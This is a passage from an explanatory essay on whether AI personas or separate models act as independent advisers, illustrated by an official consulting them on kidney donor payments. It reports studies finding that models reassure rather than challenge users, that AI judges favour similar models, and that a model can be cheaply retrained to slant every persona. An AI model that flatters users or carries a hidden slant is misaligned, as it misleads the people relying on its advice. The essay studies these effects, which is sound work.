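Assigning a role might also make a model more accurate, which would help even if errors still overlapped across roles. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *Playing Pretend* (2025) with six models from OpenAI and Google. The models answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, answering each question 25 times per prompt. Some prompts described a world-class expert in a named field, and others a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

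Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, even when the field matched the question. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with all five expert roles on the second set of questions. The engineer role raised its accuracy by about 9 points, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gains. Roles with little knowledge often reduced accuracy, and the toddler role did so in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert from the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of about 11 of the 25 attempts at each question. A simulated surgeon might similarly refuse to answer the official's question about the health budget.

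In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss with smaller open models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, then got it wrong when told to answer as a mathematics expert. They suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Personas did improve writing, formatting and the extraction of information from text, and a "safety monitor" role made models refuse more harmful requests. The official may therefore get a better-organised memo from her simulated health economist, but with less reliable facts.

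Neither study measured whether roles make errors less correlated. A role can leave average accuracy unchanged but change which questions the model gets right, which would be useful in a panel. Basil and colleagues saw large changes in both directions on individual questions. Some of those changes could be chance, but different roles might also fail on different questions. If so, the official would have to weigh the benefit of more varied errors against any loss of accuracy from the roles.

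### Telling copies to differ

The official might tell her advisers to disagree. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models and people can give different answers on purpose when they cannot communicate. They asked 301 Americans and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some had only to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or avoid matching it. Each model's partner was another copy of the same model.

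| Instruction | Pairs of people who matched | Pairs of copies that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The models understood the task. Their written reasoning in the third condition was mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies of the same model often chose the same obscure thing. When told to differ, copies matched from 11% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Pairs of different models given the same instruction matched 9% of the time.

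A higher temperature and personas based on the human participants' characteristics both made matches less frequent. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. Having the model write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random helped more, though the copies still had trouble choosing randomly. These questions have no right answers, so the experiment measures overlap in choices, not in errors. It suggests that an official who wants five different objections to paying donors should ask for all five in one conversation, where the model has its earlier answers in context, instead of asking five copies for one original objection each.

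## How independent separately trained models are

The official could replace her five roles with five models from different companies. But separate models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is equivalent to far fewer independent votes than it has members.

### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

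The average error correlation between two models was 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but with votes that were independent after accounting for item difficulty. The table compares the real panel with that simulation on the main test and three others, each with 1,000 items.

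| Task | Effective votes from 9 | Majority vote | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better of two hypotheses | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

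The vote never clearly beat the best model, but the official wouldn't know in advance which model was best. On the main test, the vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average model. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy raised the vote's score only to 72.2%. Adding models also helped little, since five provided 1.96 effective votes and no number of similar models would provide more than about 2.6.

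Unanimous agreement among the nine models was weaker evidence of a correct label than it would be among independent judges. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. That is an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The correlation was 0.44 for both the two OpenAI models and the two Meta models, and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Two same-company pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer well, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, which made them equivalent to about 1.25 independent votes. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.16 and were equivalent to about 1.7.

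Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. In the study of repeated draws described earlier, the errors of models that reasoned were less correlated across their own draws. Reasoning may therefore make one model's answers vary more while leading different models to the same mistakes, although the tasks in the two studies were too different to be sure.

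### What counts as a mistake

Kohli's main test counts the label people chose most often as correct, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the most contested third. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. Some of these shared errors are probably defensible readings. By the same standard, five models that all called kidney payments exploitative would be "wrong" if most people disagreed.

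However, contested items don't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth the fewest, 1.99, on the chatbot answers, where the answer key did not come from a divided human vote.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three language tasks, which correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, far below those of the models. But the test favours people because it defines the right answer as the one most people gave, so it can't count a mistake shared by most people, though it can count one shared by the models. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the pooled answers instead of following particular people from item to item. People are probably more independent than these models, but the size of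 the gap is uncertain.

### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, two models can give different wrong answers. The official would then at least see them disagree. It is worse if both give the same wrong answer, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

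Random picking is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, because good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong answer that even people with nothing in common often choose. Similar training therefore can't explain all of the agreement above chance.

Kim and colleagues also examined why some pairs of models agreed more than others. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to their regression for that leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on errors about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for an average pair. An official who picks the best model from each of five companies may therefore get a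 panel whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

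Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81% of questions. If they agree on 95% instead, their similarity is 0.73. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. By this measure, the mistakes of leading models became more alike as the models became more capable.

Faulty answer keys may contribute to this trend. When a key is wrong, good models are likely to agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. Both studies used versions of MMLU, whose errors have prompted at least one corrected edition. As models improve, these questions make up a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

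The overlap also matters when an official asks one model to grade the others. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

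### Forecasts and points of law

Some of the official's questions are forecasts, such as whether unpaid donations will fall if payment begins. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. The correlation was 0.78 when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

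This measure makes forecasters look more alike than they are, because both errors include the same outcome. For example, two forecasters might both average 50% but vary around it independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, mostly because neither could predict the outcomes. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The contrast may therefore be much smaller than it seems.

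All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Any average of the three would overestimate it by at least 7 points.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because models make the same mistakes.

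That is true compared with the best model, but the vote beat the average model's score of about 75% by nearly 10 points. Only four of the 15 models did better than the vote. An official who didn't know which model was most accurate on Colombian law would have done well to use it. But correlated errors still made the vote much less accurate than it would have been with independent models. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

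At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues treat as a sign of the models' collective knowledge. But as with the 31 personas, the figure is almost no evidence of knowledge, because if 15 people guessed at random among the four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Why separate models overlap

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet text. If most web pages repeat an outdated figure for the cost of dialysis, several models may learn it. Spiro found weak evidence that models also absorb people's habits of judgment. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' bias across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters. But five data points are very few, and the pattern did not hold for questions resolved later.

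Post-training may make models more alike. Developers reward many of the same qualities, such as helpfulness, balance and politeness, and often use human ratings or other models' scores to judge answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that scoring models match human ratings less well when people disagree about which of two comparable answers is better. Training on these scores could teach a model to favour one conventional answer over others that many people like as much.

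Models may also be trained on one another's output. A developer can train its own model on thousands of answers written by a strong model, and model-written text also reaches training data through the web. Outsiders usually can't see when either has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, another company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, with no publicly stated connection between the two.

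Other shared mistakes come from missing information. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include, or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. A panel would fail in the same way if it were asked about a change made to organ donation law last month, however different its members were. Giving every adviser the text of the law would help more than adding another adviser.

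None of these studies shows how much each cause contributes. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data, and no one has trained comparable models that differ in only one of these respects.

### Similar answers to open questions

Most of the official's questions are open-ended, and separate models also tend to answer such questions similarly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users 50 times. They measured similarity in meaning by the cosine between the answers' embeddings. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

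Different models sometimes even used the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began part of a phone-case advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these figures mean. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. But two advertisements for the same phone case will be more alike than an advertisement and a poem, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request, though some remains under a stricter comparison. They also reject the claim that the metaphors about time fall into two clusters, and show that prompting reliably makes answers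 more varied. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. The latest version of the original paper describes the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

People's answers to the same request make a better baseline. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for hypotheses about puzzling events, such as stars vanishing one by one, and had three judges group the answers that expressed the same idea. Twenty answers written by people without AI contained 7.5 different ideas on average. Twenty answers from GPT-5.4 contained 1.8. A mixture of ten other models, playing various personas, produced 7.2. Repeated answers from a single model are therefore much less varied than people's answers, but a mixed panel's answers can be nearly as varied.

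### Correlations from different tasks can't be ranked

The 18 specialist personas that compared short stories had an average error correlation of 0.39, the same as Kohli's nine separate models. This does not mean that personas are as independent as separate models, because error correlation depends on the questions as well as the advisers.

Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, and their errors on any given question are independent. On a test made up only of hard questions, their error correlation is 0. On a test that is half easy and half hard, the same two advisers have an error correlation of 0.375, because both do better on the easy half. A test with many easy questions and a few nearly impossible ones can make the members of any panel appear to make nearly the same errors.

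The studies also measure different things. Kohli correlated right and wrong answers, Spiro correlated numerical errors that included the outcome, and Kim and colleagues counted matching answers only when both models were wrong. Changing the number of answer options would change Kim and colleagues' figure even if the models stayed the same.

A fair test would put the same questions to three panels of equal size and similar accuracy: repeated samples from one model, one model given different personas, and separate models. Kohli did not test personas and notes that they might change the correlations. In the experiment on giving deliberately different answers, described earlier, copies of one model matched more often than separate models did on the same task. But the experiment measured choices with no right answer, so it doesn't show which panel would catch more mistakes.

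### More roles or more models

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to separating the two sources of variety, though for creative answers and not for errors. They used four hypothesis tasks and four short-story tasks, and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same task. They compared three groups:

1. One Qwen model with no persona.
2. The same model with randomly chosen personas, such as "A crime novels enthusiast who lives in Washington D.C."
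3. Five models from different developers, including that Qwen model, all with personas.

When the AI wrote the whole answer, adding personas increased the variety of hypotheses by an amount equal to 24% of the variety in people's own answers, and adding the other four models brought a further 20%. For stories, the gains were 31% and 15%. Personas accounted for more than half of the total gain, and they cost much less than accounts with four other companies.

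Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of mixing models only after adding personas, so they don't know how much variety five models would have had without personas. Mixing might have looked more valuable if they had tested it first, when there was more room for improvement.

The balance also shifted toward mixing models when the AI developed a person's ideas or finished a person's draft. Mixing models added 8 to 12%, while personas added 2 to 7%. An official who wants different revisions of a draft memo may therefore gain more from consulting other models than from assigning personas. The AI had less freedom to invent in these settings, which may explain why personas mattered less.

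### When quality outweighs diversity

A weak adviser can add to coverage with one good idea, but can make the result worse if the official combines the advisers' answers into one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a popular way to combine answers, in which several models answer a question and another model reads their answers and writes an improved one. Their combination of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a GPT-4 judge prefers an answer to one written by GPT-4, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

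Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the gain came from using different models or simply from combining several answers. The six models they tested scored between 25.4% and 53.1% individually. Combining one answer from each model raised the score to 59.1%, while combining six answers from the strongest model raised it to 65.7%.

The judge in that test was a language model, and such judges favour models like themselves. However, the result also held on general knowledge, computer code and mathematics, which have answer keys. Li and colleagues compared 13 mixtures of three small models, with each model strongest in one subject. In each subject, six answers from the best model beat every mixture, by as little as 0.1 percentage points on general knowledge and as much as 3.8 on code. When they combined the subjects into a single test, so that no model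 was best at everything, two mixtures came out ahead, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

Across more than 200 experiments, combined answers tended to be better when the inputs were higher in quality and when they were more diverse, but quality had the stronger effect. The advantage of repeated sampling depends on knowing which model is best for the question. Li and colleagues used benchmark scores to identify that model, but an official with an unusual question about organ donation may have no comparable measure.

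A small example shows when weaker advisers are worth including. Suppose the official's best adviser is right with probability q, and she adds two others who are each right with probability p. All three are independent, the question has two options, and the majority decides. The newcomers change the outcome only when both disagree with the best adviser. They correct a mistake with probability (1 − q)p² and overrule a right answer with probability q(1 − p)², so adding them helps only if

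(p / (1 − p))² > q / (1 − q).

If the best adviser is right 90% of the time, adding two independent advisers improves a majority vote only if each is right more than 75% of the time. Two at 70% would lower accuracy from 90% to 87%, while two at 80% would raise it to 93%. If the two added advisers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they will overrule the best adviser's right answers more often, so they must be more accurate to improve the vote.

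Diversity becomes more valuable when the candidates are similar in quality. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) that choosing the most accurate models is the best policy if errors are independent, but not in general. They propose choosing models one at a time, each for the information it adds to those already chosen. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this method did better than choosing the same number of models by accuracy alone. The method requires questions with known answers, because the official can't otherwise tell a model that makes different mistakes from one that makes more mistakes.

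Turkmen and colleagues also calculate what a very large panel could achieve. They assume that every model has accuracy α and that a hidden score determines whether it errs on a question. If any two models' scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, even an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 9% of the time.

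## Framings and moral defaults that survive a change of role

People disagree about whether payment exploits poor donors, so the official can't count how many of her advisers get it wrong. She can still check how much of the advice changes with the role. If the Kantian and the utilitarian reach opposite verdicts but overlook the same people, they disagree less than they seem to.

### What a role changes easily

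A role prompt readily changes which moral principles a model endorses. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant 15 considerations are to right and wrong and how much they agree with 15 moral statements. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas. On a typical question, the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model, compared with at most about 0.3 when one persona answered the same question repeatedly.

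When given roles, the most susceptible model shifted only 1.6 times as much as the least susceptible. Consistency under repetition varied about thirtyfold across models, and the Claude models were the most consistent. Costa and colleagues infer that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training, which is similar across companies, and that consistency comes from post-training. This inference is indirect because they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

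*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that personas also changed the answers of every open model tested on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places political views on an economic and a social axis. Larger models covered a wider range of positions. Right-authoritarian descriptions moved every model in the intended direction, while left-libertarian ones had less predictable effects.

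On kidney payments, then, the official can expect a utilitarian who supports payment because it saves lives and a Kantian who opposes it because it treats the donor's body as a means. They differ in verdict, vocabulary and cited principle. But an adviser writing a memo has to decide which considerations to raise, while someone answering a questionnaire rates the ones listed.

### What a role leaves open

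"Answer as a Kantian" leaves much of a memo unspecified, and the model may fill the gaps in the same way for every role. Four things in the kidney advice could stay the same:

1. The options. Every adviser compares a cash payment with no payment, and none suggests covering donors' lost wages or giving them priority if they later need a kidney themselves.
2. The relevant facts. Every adviser discusses donors' health after surgery, and none asks how many people already sell kidneys illegally.
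3. What counts as harm. Every adviser counts a poor donor's regret as a harm of payment, and none counts a death on the waiting list as a harm of forbidding it.
4. When to hedge. Every adviser ends by recommending a small trial and more consultation, including the Kantian, whose argument would rule out the trial as well.

These examples are invented. Researchers have tested the last two more than the first two, because a test with fixed answers can't show which options a model would have thought of in a given role.

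*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined how four models assign blame in personal conflicts. It used 131 cases on which human judges were evenly split, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged each case as 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. Scores ran from 1, which put the blame firmly on the person telling the story, to 5, which put it on the other people involved. The human average was 3.

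On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, but not Qwen3, every group of personas averaged below 3. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the storyteller most and libertarian-left personas least, but all the groups leaned the same way. The lean was small in at least GPT-4o, which averaged 2.86 without a persona. These models therefore share a tilt in how they assign blame, but only on average, and Liu and colleagues found enough individual personas on opposite sides to stage debates between them.

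### One dilemma, two framings

People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. An adviser with this bias may seem to oppose kidney payments when it only opposes taking action. The official can check which is true by asking about the same choice twice, first whether to approve payments that won't begin without her approval, and then whether to stop payments that will begin on Monday unless she intervenes.

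| Approve payments? | Stop planned payments? | What the adviser favours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Payment, both times |
| No | Yes | No payment, both times |
| No | No | Inaction, whatever the result |
| Yes | Yes | Action, whatever the result |

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied this paired-frame test to 657 ambiguous moral dilemmas. GPT-4.1-mini answered each pair as a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who puts relationships and dependants first) and a contractualist (who looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject).

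At least one persona consistently favoured one outcome while another consistently favoured the opposite on only 218 dilemmas, or 33%. All five gave the same pair of answers on another 256. On the remaining 183, the pairs differed but no two personas consistently took opposite sides. In each of these cases, at least one persona must have given the same word to both questions, and so switched its preferred outcome when the framing changed. Framing therefore overrode at least one role's preference on at least 28% of the dilemmas.

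Lee and colleagues do not report how often the personas chose inaction in both frames, even in their appendices. The 256 unanimous cases could include many in which all five personas agreed on a real outcome, or many in which all five preferred to do nothing both times. The researchers also did not score GPT-4.1-mini without a role, so their results can't show whether roles weaken its omission bias.

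The test also assumes that a persona true to its philosophy should favour the same outcome in both frames. This holds for a utilitarian, who cares only about results, but many deontologists, who judge acts by duties and not by results alone, think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A Kantian who declines both to start the payments and to stop them might be applying a principle. Some of the 183 cases may therefore be disagreements that the test could not detect.

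Most of the disagreement came from the utilitarian role. The utilitarian and the Kantian took opposite sides on 166 dilemmas, the Kantian and the virtue ethicist on 30, and the virtue ethicist and the contractualist on 12. No philosophers answered the same questions, so real Kantians and Aristotelians might agree about as often. But an official who adds a virtue ethicist to a panel that already has a Kantian and a contractualist should not expect many new verdicts.

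### How common omission bias is

The study's published bias scores come from models with no persona. In the main test of eight models, the share of the 218 contested dilemmas with inaction chosen in both frames ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Five additional models scored between 6% and 25%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones from the same family. A model with a low score can still be inconsistent, as Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both frames on 23% of the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) that found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, but it used only 13 pairs.

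The role panel did detect difficult questions well. The eight models' omission bias averaged about 30% on the dilemmas that divided the personas and about 12% on a random sample of the others. If the official's ethical roles split over payment, she should be more suspicious of how she worded the question to any single adviser.

Omission bias also depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. The personas had to answer yes or no first and then justify the answer. In a separate test of the eight models without personas, reasoning step by step before answering reduced the average omission bias from 30% to 14%. Stating a general moral principle first reduced it to 21%, although it made the bias much worse in one small Llama model. Some of the change was overcorrection, since the share of cases in which the models chose action in both frames rose from 6% to 14% with step-by-step reasoning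 and to 11% with a stated principle.

Two other remedies, which both began with the model giving a tentative answer, increased the bias. It rose to 40% when the model then argued against its answer, and to 57% when it then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early preference for inaction shapes the reasoning that follows. The official could therefore ask each role to state its principle before its verdict, and present both framings to each role in separate conversations.

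### Ten values doing most of the work

Even a consistent adviser may draw on too few values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared the reasons that people and ten models gave for their judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Liu and colleagues used. The researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models mostly shared people's common values but relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

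A panel on kidney payments might therefore return to the donor's autonomy in every role, even if the economist called it free choice and the Kantian called it consent. It might also give other concerns less space than people would. People mentioned inclusivity 41% more often than the models did, and child welfare, which matters if a donor has a family to support, about 7% more often.

The researchers tried demographic personas as a remedy. They measured the gap between the share of people who found an action acceptable and the share of a model's answers that rated it acceptable. With personas based on age and gender or on traits inferred from people's Reddit activity, the average gap was 27 to 29 percentage points. Without personas, the best single models had gaps of 23 to 25 points, and a mixture of all ten models had a gap of 22. The personas did not specify a moral outlook, so the result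 does not show that a Kantian persona would also fail.

A prompt that specified values worked much better. For each answer, the researchers drew a small set of weighted values according to how often people mentioned them on that topic, and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell to 8 points. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of mentions, still a larger share than among people. The researchers took the value frequencies from the same human comments they used for scoring, so the method might help less on unfamiliar questions.

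When the researchers built the prompts from six broad moral foundations instead, the answers came no closer to people's. A label like "care ethicist" is similarly broad, so the official might do better to tell an adviser to weigh fairness to unpaid donors, the needs of dependent children and the dignity of the poor. She could take this list from interviews with real donors.

### The adviser who always reassures

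Human advisers also vary in how willing they are to challenge someone. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to people's problems into five approaches: constructive support, constructive challenge, the failed version of each (comfort that indulges the person and criticism that offers no way forward), and neutral, practical help.

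Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46.2% of highly rated human replies took the supportive approach. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91.3% and 99.8%. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an effective number of approaches,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of replies that take approach i. It is 5 if an adviser uses all five equally and 1 if it uses only one. People scored 3.87 and the models scored 1.01 to 1.45. Another model classified the replies, and using a different classifier changed the size of the difference but not its direction.

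The researchers call this narrowing "persona collapse", but by "persona" they mean the approach a single reply takes, and they gave the three models no role to play. Post-training seems to contribute. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, the supportive share rose from 26.9% before post-training to 74.0% after it.

If the reassuring manner survives a role prompt, all five advisers could politely call the official's draft thoughtful and suggest small additions. The study offers some evidence that instructions only partly remove this manner. Without guidance, Olmo produced a constructive challenge within six attempts in only 7.9% of the situations that called for one. This rose to 21.7% when the researchers told it how challenging the reply should be. Olmo is a small model, and larger ones may follow such an instruction better.

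Training on human replies restored the variety but made the advice worse. When the human reply challenged someone constructively, 57 to 68% of the trained models' replies were unconstructive criticism. Experienced advice-givers preferred these models' replies to the original model's in only about a quarter of comparisons.

The most successful of 13 training methods began by having the model write its own replies, guided by human ones. The researchers trained it on the replies whose approach was closest to the human's, then rewarded it for the quality of its advice. In 56.3% of comparisons, human raters expected the trained model's advice to help more in the longer term than the original model's, but they also judged it slightly more likely to do harm. An official who consults commercial models can't retrain them this way, so she has to rely on her prompt.

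### When researchers changed the model's leaning

The studies so far compare roles within a model whose leaning stays fixed. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) changed the leaning in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They gave a model the backstories of 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had the characters discuss gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another character received only the instruction "You are an American", and its answers were used to measure the model's default opinion. The characters repeatedly rated how serious each problem was, from 0 to 10.

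The partisans drifted towards the default opinion. On every topic except immigration, the default was close to the Democrats' position, so the Republicans moved most. The partisans still drifted when the default character was absent, so they were probably not just yielding to a third speaker. The drift also occurred when two Republicans talked to each other.

The researchers then had the model answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained it on those 2,000 answers. They repeated the debates with the same character backstories. On climate change, all three characters now rated the problem as less serious, including the Democrat. On immigration, the ratings rose. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Anyone able to retrain the model could therefore shift a whole panel with little computation, without changing the role prompts that the official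 sees.

This is the most direct evidence that a leaning in a model's weights carries over into the roles it plays, but it comes from retraining Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The training used one kind of political speech, which may have weakened the model's ability to play anyone else. A company that wanted to favour its own product might train more narrowly, and we can't predict the effects of that from this experiment.

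Later work also found this drift but complicates the explanation for it. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the debates with five newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated the speakers' attitudes, because a speaker rating itself might add its own bias. Mistral 7B was one of the models that had leaned left in the original study, so it may not have been neutral. Republicans again moved towards the Democrats, who mostly stayed where they were. But on some topics, characters from the same party made one another more extreme, which Taubenfeld and colleagues had not seen.

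Some drift comes from a tendency to agree rather than from an opinion about the topic. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), two characters usually converged on a position that depended on the topic and was often close to the model's unprompted opinion. But on some topics, one model's characters drifted towards agreeing with the statement they had to rate, even when the researchers reversed its meaning. This drift would have looked like a political leaning if the researchers had tested only one wording.

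### Whether a slant reaches every role

Framings and moral defaults may survive a change of role because all the roles share the same weights. A short role description settles only a few of the judgments that go into a piece of advice. The rest come from the model's training, and nothing in the prompt makes a surgeon persona differ from an economist persona on them. The personas then agree on those points because of their shared training, and their agreement is easily mistaken for independent support.

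Comparing roles doesn't expose such a slant. Suppose that role r would rate kidney payments at dᵣ on a ten-point scale if the model had no leaning, and that the model adds the same slant s to every role. The difference between two roles is

(d₁ + s) − (d₂ + s) = d₁ − d₂.

If the utilitarian's rating should be 7 and the Kantian's 2, a slant of one point towards payment makes them 8 and 3. They still differ by the correct five points. As with the shared bias in an average of estimates, adding more roles doesn't help. The official would need to compare the ratings with something outside the model, such as answers from real people or from a model with a different leaning.

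The best reply is that a model can present views it does not favour, just as a historian can explain a doctrine she rejects. Its default opinions belong to only one of the many characters it can play. On this view, they do not constrain the answers it gives when prompted to play a Kantian.

The questionnaire results favour this reply, since personas moved moral and political answers in every model tested. Prompts that specified values also support it, because they brought out reasons the same models rarely volunteered. Kumar and colleagues add weaker evidence. When a situation called for a constructive challenge, Olmo's replies offered one only 5% of the time, although a simple classifier could recognise 75% of these situations from the model's internal activity before it replied. The model seems to have had information that its default manner kept out of the answer. But a similar classifier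 that used only the model's initial encoding of the words did nearly as well across all the approaches, so the result may show little more than that the question itself contains strong clues.

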